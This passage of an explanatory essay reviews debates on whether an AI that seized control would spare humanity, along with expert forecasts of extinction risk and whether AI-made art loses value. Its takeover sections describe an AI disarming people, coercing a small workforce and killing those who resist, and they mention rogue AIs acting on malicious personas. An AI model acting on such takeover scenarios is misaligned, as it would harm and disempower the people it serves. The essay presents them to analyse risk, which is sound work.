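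His other reply is that an AI's slight concern could easily be for the wrong thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but it might prefer an improved imitation to the people who exist. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might edit humanity to suit its taste, much as a conservationist might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature. Another supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, considers an AI that values truth and enjoys the sort of truths that people express, and says it could produce more of those truths without keeping any people.

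Christiano answers that concern for others usually includes listening to them. Most humans trying to help a weaker species would stop if its members begged them to. An AI that took any notice of what people wanted would quickly learn that they did not want to die or be rebuilt. In a later exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people around but warp them.

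I doubt anyone can justifiably be very confident here. Humans are a single example, and they were produced by a process that differs from AI training in ways that could matter. But a single example is still evidence that intelligence and mild kindness can go together, and the amount of kindness in question is tiny. Soares has good reasons to doubt that people would flourish under such an AI, but those reasons give weaker support to the claim that nobody would survive.

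### When slight concern would fail

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might let them die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes ways this could happen.

The AI might be impatient. A very patient AI would lose less than a billionth of what it will eventually have if it waited a month. But an AI that valued next year's results 5% less than this year's, as a human investor might, would lose about 0.4% of everything it cared about, roughly four million times as much. Slight concern for people would be far too little to make it accept that loss. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people instead.

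Several AIs might be racing each other. Suppose two of them have equal industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. It ends up half the size of its rival, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third, even though the pause barely reduces what the two will have together in the long run. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to pause together, if each could check that the other had paused. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for there to be a long race.

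The AI might also have aims that leave no room for people, such as turning the Earth into one giant data centre, or it might dislike humans. Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them depends on what "slightly" means. If it set aside a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became, that would be enough to save them. But if it valued humanity's survival only as much as, say, one extra star, it would not give up a galaxy of billions of stars to save them, even if that galaxy were a tiny fraction of its wealth. The argument that an AI would spare people because they need so little of its wealth therefore works only if it sets aside a fixed share for them.

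Finally, even if sparing humans were a minor priority, the AI might never get round to doing it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence would probably do better, but isn't sure.

Survivors might still lose the Earth. An AI willing to use only a very small share of its resources on humanity could move everyone into shelters and let the oceans boil. It could use even less by scanning people's brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt counts as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

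Some writers add that an AI might spare people because someone else would give it something in return. It might one day meet an alien civilisation that valued living humans, or it might bargain with a civilisation it could never communicate with, each side working out what the other would want and acting accordingly. Greenblatt takes both possibilities seriously. Soares thinks an AI might well sell records of human brains to aliens, but has called one theory of bargaining without contact "mumbojumbo". Nobody has evidence that suitable trading partners exist or would care about humans in particular, so this is a poor thing to rely on.

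### How many people would die after a takeover?

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. This expected value doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die, since an even chance of everyone dying or everyone surviving would give the same figure.

The estimate starts with industrial expansion:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or because of trade.
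2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive fails, for reasons such as impatience or a race. That leaves about a 70% chance that people are protected (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68).
3. There is a 30% chance that the motive is much larger, which cuts the chance of failure to about 15% and raises the chance of protection slightly, to 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. Allowing for this, there is about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

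Greenblatt then adds the other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average, including any extinction |
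| All causes | About 25% | About 35% of people die on average if humanity survives |

The last row gives the overall figure. A 25% chance that everyone dies, plus a 75% chance that 35% die, comes to 51%.

These are guesses, as Greenblatt says, and the result is very sensitive to the 85% in the first step. Greenblatt has put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind of its own accord at roughly 50%, with trade making up the rest of the 85%. Someone who gives no weight to trade would put the chance of protection at about 43% rather than 72%, which would roughly double the chance that expansion kills most people. One reader of the estimate put the chance of any concern at all at no more than 10–15%, even after allowing for aliens. On that view, people would lack protection in nearly nine takeovers out of ten.

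The researcher John Clark Levin arrives at a much higher figure, with 89% of people dying on average after a takeover. He expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, for several reasons:

- People would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, they would do everything they could to stop the AI, which would then have a reason to exterminate them.
- Defences tend to hold and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.
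- Killing about half of humanity would take an unusual combination of power and restraint. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.
- A rogue AI might not be a careful calculator. Today's systems often misbehave when they slip into a confused or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might kill people even at great cost to itself.

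The comparison with airliners is weaker than it looks because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, whereas people live on different continents and under different governments. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, so some disasters do kill many people but not everyone. An intelligent enemy could kill the survivors, but it would need a reason to. The resistance Levin describes would give it one while people can still do damage. Once a takeover is complete, though, the AI could disarm people more easily than they could threaten it.

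Levin's last reason is harder to answer. Much of the case for survival assumes that the AI will notice that keeping people alive takes few resources, and will act sensibly on that. Human leaders have done enormous harm that gained them nothing, and a badly trained AI could do the same.

Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from what counts as a takeover. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if takeovers are the 37% of cases in which at least 1% of people die, and about half of humanity dies in the middle group (33 / 37 = 0.89). This calculation leaves out any takeover in which almost nobody dies. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average share of people killed in a takeover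 would fall to about 70%.

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements over these figures should change what anyone does, because people would lose control of their future either way. But most people care a great deal whether they and their children would survive a takeover. The estimates also suggest which deaths might be avoidable even if a takeover were not. Preventing a war between AIs, or a pandemic released during a failed takeover, could save billions of people who would otherwise die before any AI had decided what to do with the Earth.

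## How likely is it that AI causes human extinction?

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction assumes that AI has already taken over. The overall chance also depends on how likely a takeover is, and on whether people could die out without one, for example in a pandemic that terrorists design with AI. With or without a takeover, killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because people live on every continent, on remote islands and at polar research stations.

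### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, says his team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The researchers then looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

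They concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, though a deliberate effort to heat the planet might not if nobody noticed and stopped it. Overall, the team found that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out.

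Human extinction would be very hard to cause because even a tiny fraction of the population is a lot of people. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 5,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of them.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

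- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer thinks that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

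The first requirement, that an AI have extinction as its objective, is too strict. An AI that was merely indifferent to human extinction could cause it by covering the Earth in factories until the oceans boiled. The RAND team was right that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but it did not study industrial expansion.

Vermeer argues against halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The study supports this advice only weakly, since the benefits must be weighed against the size of the risk, which the team did not estimate. Vermeer's other recommendations are easier to accept, because fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance would be useful even if AI proved harmless.

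### What if the AI were already in control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for action on such dangers, objects that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could then use any means to cause extinction and take as long as it needed.

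This is a strong objection to RAND's more reassuring conclusions. Secrecy and isolated communities would matter much less if nobody could resist. But the AI would still have to take over first, and we don't know how hard that would be. The Dutch also had good reason to expect most of them would survive an occupation, while people who expected to be exterminated would have less reason to surrender.

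An AI with no deadline would also have less urgent reason to kill people. If it were completely secure, it could leave them alone for centuries. As long as it needed people to maintain its hardware, it would have to leave them alone, or at least spare a large workforce.

### Why a robot economy would be a turning point

While AI depends on people to keep its hardware running, an AI with any long-term aim would defeat its own purpose by killing everyone.

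In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when this protection might end. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep itself running and expand its own population without any human work, physical or mental. It would need mines, chip factories and power plants, and robots to operate and repair them.

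Self-sufficiency would remove one of AI's reasons to keep people alive, but it would not give AI a reason to kill them. Self-sufficiency also matters less for some routes to extinction. Terrorists might release a pathogen without caring what happened to computers afterwards, and a badly malfunctioning AI might destroy the people it depended on. These catastrophes would be more likely to leave survivors, because nothing would be left to hunt them down.

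The protection could weaken long before it disappeared. If an AI needed only 10,000 people and could direct each of them through an earpiece, it could threaten them into working and would have no practical need for the other eight billion. Lee thinks a society run in roughly this way might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but that it would take tens of millions of workers. Someone has to be there when a machine breaks down at a mine in Chile, and other work has to be done in forests, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

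### When could AI do without people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Her essay *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) calls it plausible within five to ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which could change quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week may not be worth buying. Lee also saw delivery robots work well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company behind them was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

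The size of a robot workforce depends heavily on how long the robots last. If factories made 10,000 capable robots this year and doubled their output every year, after ten doublings they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. That would be close to the workforce Lee has in mind if they all still worked. But if each robot lasted only a year, about 10 million would be working. Output would reach 100 million a year after another three or four years of doubling.

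A lack of practical knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee suspects it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny self-copying machines, partly based on biology.

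Other experts expect slower progress even in office work. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable price. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it around 2050. Self-sufficient AI would presumably come later, since it would also have to do physical work.

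These dates may be too late. In the same survey, the experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. But progress on software tasks is a poor guide to progress on hardware such as elbow motors, so this result supports Cotra's optimism about the AI that controls robots more than Cotra's optimism about the robots' hardware.

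### What forecasters say about mass death and extinction

The institute asked the same panel about AI disasters in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a catastrophe means an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert gave these chances that AI would directly cause one:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
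| If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. AI already seems to have passed the slow scenario in software and mathematics, but robots are still far from the rapid one. The median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, so AI would account for most of the risk.

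Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill 10% of people, since smaller disasters might frighten governments into acting first. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

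A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive. The institute's published results do not include a figure for extinction, but one of its older projects, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, allows a rough estimate. Participants forecast both outcomes and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. AI experts gave a 12% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of it causing extinction. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

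Both groups therefore thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as a catastrophe. If the 2026 panel thought the same, its 10% estimate for a catastrophe with rapid progress would correspond to about a 2% chance of extinction by 2100, and its 2% estimate with slow progress to about 0.4%. This is only a guess at the panel's views, and these figures are based on medians, while individual answers varied enormously. In the tournament, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

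The largest survey of AI researchers is also getting old. The research group AI Impacts conducted it in autumn 2023, surveying 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (reproduced in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

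In a survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, the median estimate from 1,321 researchers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But respondents could want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so this result doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

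Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the models were trained on human writing that probably included the surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys, forecasters or similar authorities.

### Why it matters who answers

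People who choose to work on a danger, or to attend an event about it, are usually more worried about it than others. Before a Harvard event, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey, but much of the gap between the two results probably comes from who chose to attend.

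In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already took the subject seriously, so the results reflect opinion in that community more than expert opinion in general.

The opposite bias is also possible, because researchers who build AI may not want to believe that their work is dangerous, and many have never studied how people might lose control of it. Superforecasters are skilled at predicting elections and wars, where they get regular feedback, but nobody has had practice at predicting extinction. None of these groups is an obviously reliable source for the probability of extinction.

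Individual estimates vary even more:

- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in an essay by Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*
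- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### What counts as doom?

The 2023 question combined extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment, so people with very different estimates of extinction could have given the same answer. Someone who answered 20% could have thought there was a 1% chance that everyone would die and a 19% chance that humanity would survive permanently under machine rule. Or they could have thought that disempowerment would always end in death and given extinction a 20% chance. One person at the February meeting put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

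David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, estimated the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80% in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. By doom, he meant the destruction of almost everything he values, which need not involve extinction. He mentioned a future in which people are "not literally dead" but exist only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs, though many people would call that death.

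Wiblin asked how the figure would change if Duvenaud thought a future full of intelligent beings was good, even if they did things he didn't find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to perhaps 5% or 10%. His predictions stayed the same, but fewer outcomes counted as bad. Neither number is an estimate of the chance of extinction, because the higher one includes futures in which people survive in some form, and the lower one leaves out futures in which people die and impressive successors replace them.

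Forecasts of smaller disasters can also be mistaken for forecasts of extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the study counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, according to its summary, *New paper*, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

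Headlines add to the confusion between loss of control and extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That is alarming from a cautious researcher, but Christiano has also argued that an AI in control might well spare people.

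### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can, because humanity can go extinct only once and nobody would be left to check. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain can see the next day whether it rained, and can measure their accuracy over hundreds of such forecasts.

Human survival to 2100 wouldn't do much to settle which estimate is right either. Suppose you think 5% and 0.4% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by 2100. If people are still here then, your confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 51% (0.996 / (0.996 + 0.95) = 0.51).

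Forecasts that give extinction a high probability by an early date are easier to test. If a 70% and a 5% chance of extinction within three years seem equally credible at the start, surviving those three years would leave the 70% figure with only a 24% chance of having been right. But Williams's 70% applies only without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, so even this forecast may go untested.

The wording of a question can affect people's estimates more than their knowledge does. According to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the 2022 tournament's results, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. A change that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Someone who is unsure may pick 1% or 5% because these feel like small numbers, even though a 1% chance of everyone dying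 is very high.

Forecasting projects can also misreport the answers to their questions. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had matched each scenario. It then presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The institute corrected the text after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, objected.

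One partial solution is to check how well the same people predict earlier events. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026. The experts weren't wrong, since they thought this more likely than not, but the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

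If experts are underestimating the speed of AI progress, they should probably raise their estimates of extinction risk towards the ones they gave for rapid progress, which are about five times higher for 2050 and 2100. But someone who forecasts AI progress accurately may not forecast extinction risk accurately. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI that could do every task. Even if they had predicted every benchmark result correctly, they could still be wrong about what such an AI would do with power.

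Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the danger at 10–20%. But Axios reports that he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". That fairly describes how people arrive at these numbers. A guess can still be useful, since someone who guesses 10% should support very different policies from someone who guesses one in a million.

### What can the past tell us?

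Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases used to estimate how often something happens. Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The estimate varies enormously depending on which class is chosen.

Our species has survived for about 300,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 300,000, the chance by 2100 would be about 1 in 4,000. This is a reasonable starting point for volcanoes and asteroids, but it is little help in estimating the risk from AI, which has existed for almost none of that time. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some ancient cataclysms might wipe people out if they happened now.

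Past technologies are a closer comparison, and none has killed everyone. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n attempts as 1/(n + 2). If AI is the eleventh technology of its importance, after fire, farming, electricity and so on, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. If we count a hundred earlier technologies, it is about 1%. The rule doesn't determine which technologies to count. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to count a technology that had killed everyone.

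Someone who thinks of AI as a rival species would start from much worse precedents. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human disappeared after our species spread around the world, though researchers still argue about the causes. The European conquest of the Americas killed a very large share of the inhabitants, mostly through disease, but tens of millions of their descendants are alive today. The conquerors were human, needed workers and had children with the people they conquered, so this precedent is less reassuring about conquest by machines.

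Reference classes can't settle whether AI will be more like electricity or a new species, but they do make it harder to defend an estimate by intuition alone. The record of earlier technologies can't establish a risk as low as one in a million, so anyone who gives that estimate should explain why AI is that safe. An estimate of 99% also needs explaining, because it implies that AI would be worse for us than almost any conquest in history was for the conquered.

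Another approach is to measure warning signs in the meantime. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from the mathematical models ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. The number of people AI still needs, which Cotra asks about, is another good candidate. A chip factory that ran for a year with no staff, or a mine whose robots repaired one another, would show that one of the main practical obstacles to extinction was disappearing, even if nobody could say how likely extinction had become.

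## Would art lose its value if machines made most of it?

People could keep their lives, income and votes and still find that songs, novels and paintings had stopped mattering to them. The divergence argument gives a reason to expect this. It holds that art, emotion and relationships lose value as the minds producing or sharing them grow less like human minds. Applied to art, it goes like this:

1. Art matters largely because it carries an experience, such as grief or homesickness, that the maker and the audience can both have.
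2. AI does not have such experiences, or will have experiences less and less like ours as it develops.
3. A work made by AI therefore carries no experience that we share, and a work made for an AI audience reaches nobody who shares its maker's experience.
4. Such works lack most of what makes art matter, however good they look or sound.
5. If they come to make up most of the world's art, art as a whole loses most of its value.

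The fifth step doesn't follow without a further assumption. A million machine-made songs don't make a person's song less valuable unless listeners can no longer find it or tell it apart from the others, or its writer can no longer make a living.

The first step is most convincing for works that depend on the maker's own life. In 1995 a man calling himself Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, a memoir of a childhood in Nazi concentration camps, and it won prizes. A journalist then showed that he had spent the war in Switzerland, and the publisher withdrew the book, although its text had not changed.

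A novelist may need to have felt fear and anger to write about war, but not to have fought in one. Stephen Crane had never been in a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a soldier in the American Civil War. He thought he had learned the rage of conflict on the football field. People also enjoy the beauty of sunsets and mountains, which nobody made, so beauty doesn't always depend on a maker's experience.

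### Are AI models growing less like us?

If AI has no experiences, the argument applies to everything it makes today, but nobody has a reliable test for whether it has any. If AI does have something like experiences, the argument depends on whether those experiences are becoming less like ours. Researchers can't measure that directly either, but they can compare how AI models and people organise what they know.

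An AI model turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar things usually get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If human brains organise the world in much the same way, better models should become more like us.

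Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence for this convergence came from a flaw in the measurements. Longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and a model with more layers gives researchers more chances to find a good match. They corrected for this by shuffling the data, which might pair a picture of a dog with a caption about a teapot, and checking how similar the models still looked. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the models still matched in which things they placed close together.

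One way to measure that agreement is to count how many of the ten pictures closest to a given picture in one model are also among the ten closest in another. With 1,001 pictures, two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance (10/1,000), so a much higher share is real agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also agree about which things are linked across the whole collection, but much less about the distances between them. For example, two models might both put "grief" next to "loss", while only one treats the words as nearly the same.

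Comparisons with people give a similarly mixed result. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and two early AI models made 4.7 million judgements, covering 1,854 objects, about which of several objects was the odd one out. The people and the models organised the objects in very similar ways. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that better image-recognition models more closely resemble one another and the human visual cortex. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when researchers distort pictures to make them hard to recognise, people's mistakes resemble other people's much more than any model's.

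Art depends more on feelings than on recognising objects, and the gap between machines and people is wider for feelings. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten qualities. They then tested how well the ratings explained the match between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Larger models came closer to people overall, but the biggest differences were in emotion, social meaning and how alive a thing seems, which are central to most stories.

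Bigger models don't always close such gaps. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models rated 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm, humour and slang. The ratings were similar, but the patterns behind them differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Model size made almost no difference.

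None of this suggests that AI is becoming less human-like as it improves. *CogGym* (2026), which draws on experiments from 100 papers about human thinking, tested for this trend and found no evidence of it. In the experiments used for the test, people answered 79% correctly and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73%. The model's answers were most like people's where it did best relative to them. But results from a model that does no better than people are weak evidence about one that far surpasses them.

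Similar representations would not prove shared experience. Someone blind from birth can learn that orange is more like red than blue, and can understand the relations between colours much as sighted people do, without ever having seen a colour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis, that similar internal structure does not show that two models represent the same things. The research on representations therefore counts against the claim that AI is becoming less like us, but leaves open whether it feels anything.

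### What theories of art imply

In *What Is Art?* (1897), Leo Tolstoy defined art as one person deliberately passing on a feeling to others through outward signs. His example is a boy who has met a wolf and tells the story so well that his listeners feel his fear. The story still counts as art if the boy made up the encounter, as long as he has been afraid of wolves. By this standard, a wolf story by an AI that has never felt fear is counterfeit art, even if it frightens readers.

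Tolstoy's theory led him to reject Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and nearly all of his own fiction, including *War and Peace*. Most people would reject the theory rather than agree with him about the symphony.

The critic Walter Benjamin thought part of an artwork's value came from being a unique object with its own history. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (1936), he called this quality "aura" and argued that photography and film were destroying it. There is no original of a film in the way that there is an original *Mona Lisa*. If Benjamin was right, AI does little new damage to recorded music, which lost its aura a century ago, and concerts and hand-painted pictures keep theirs. He also saw some good in the change, because copies bring art to people who could never visit the original.

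The philosopher Denis Dutton thought of every work of art as a performance, something a person has achieved. In his essay *Artistic Crimes* (1979), a listener is dazzled by the speed of a pianist playing Liszt, then learns that engineers sped up the recording. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring a feat the pianist never performed. Similarly, an AI-written symphony could be pleasant to hear without being any composer's achievement.

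The opposite view is that only the finished work counts. The critic Clive Bell argued in *Art* (1914) that we need to bring nothing from life to appreciate a picture, not even knowledge of its subject. On this view, only the arrangement of lines and colours matters, so a picture that delights people is just as good if a machine made it.

| Theory | Source of a work's value | A song AI writes from a one-line request | A song a musician spends months making with AI tools |
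|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoy | A feeling the maker has had and passes on | None, unless AI has feelings | Intact, if the feeling is the musician's |
| Benjamin | Being a unique original | No worse than other recordings | No worse than other recordings |
| Dutton | What the maker achieved | Little, at least as music | Depends on how much the musician did |
| Bell | The finished work alone | As good as it sounds | As good as it sounds |

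The divergence argument therefore holds if Tolstoy was right, partly holds if Dutton was, and fails if Bell was. Most people probably value art for several of these reasons. A parent who plays a lullaby mainly wants the baby to sleep, but the same parent might want a song at a funeral to come from someone who has lost somebody.

### What people prefer when they don't know who made it

In late 2024 a blog posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and 11,123 people tried to identify which ones a human had made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers and found that nearly 56% of people's favourites were AI pictures.

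People were also 22 percentage points more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to everyone else. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four-fifths of these believed a person had made it. The organiser had made the test harder by removing AI pictures with obvious defects, and the participants were readers of one blog, who are not typical of the public. But the results suggest that disliking AI art in principle is a poor guide to which pictures a person will like.

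Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an older experiment on poetry, in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. The raters gave an average of 5.30 out of 7 to poems by an early version of ChatGPT and 4.18 to poems by writers including Chaucer, Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot. That comparison favours the machine, because Chaucer and Eliot are hard to read without help.

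Trained readers are harder to please. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and three AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The writers and 131 members of the public then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI.

When the models had only written instructions, the expert judges preferred the human passage 83% of the time. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The public preferred the AI passages in both cases. A short imitation is much easier to write than an original novel, and the models depended on the books they imitated. Still, it would be unwise to assume that machine writing will stay bad.

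In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they no longer trusted their own judgement of good prose. Some decided that the point of writing was the process and the intention behind it rather than the quality of the result. In effect, they moved from Bell's view towards Tolstoy's after finding that they could lose by Bell's standard.

### What changes when only the label changes

Blind tests measure how good the work is. To find out whether people also care who made it, researchers give everyone the same text and change only the author's name.

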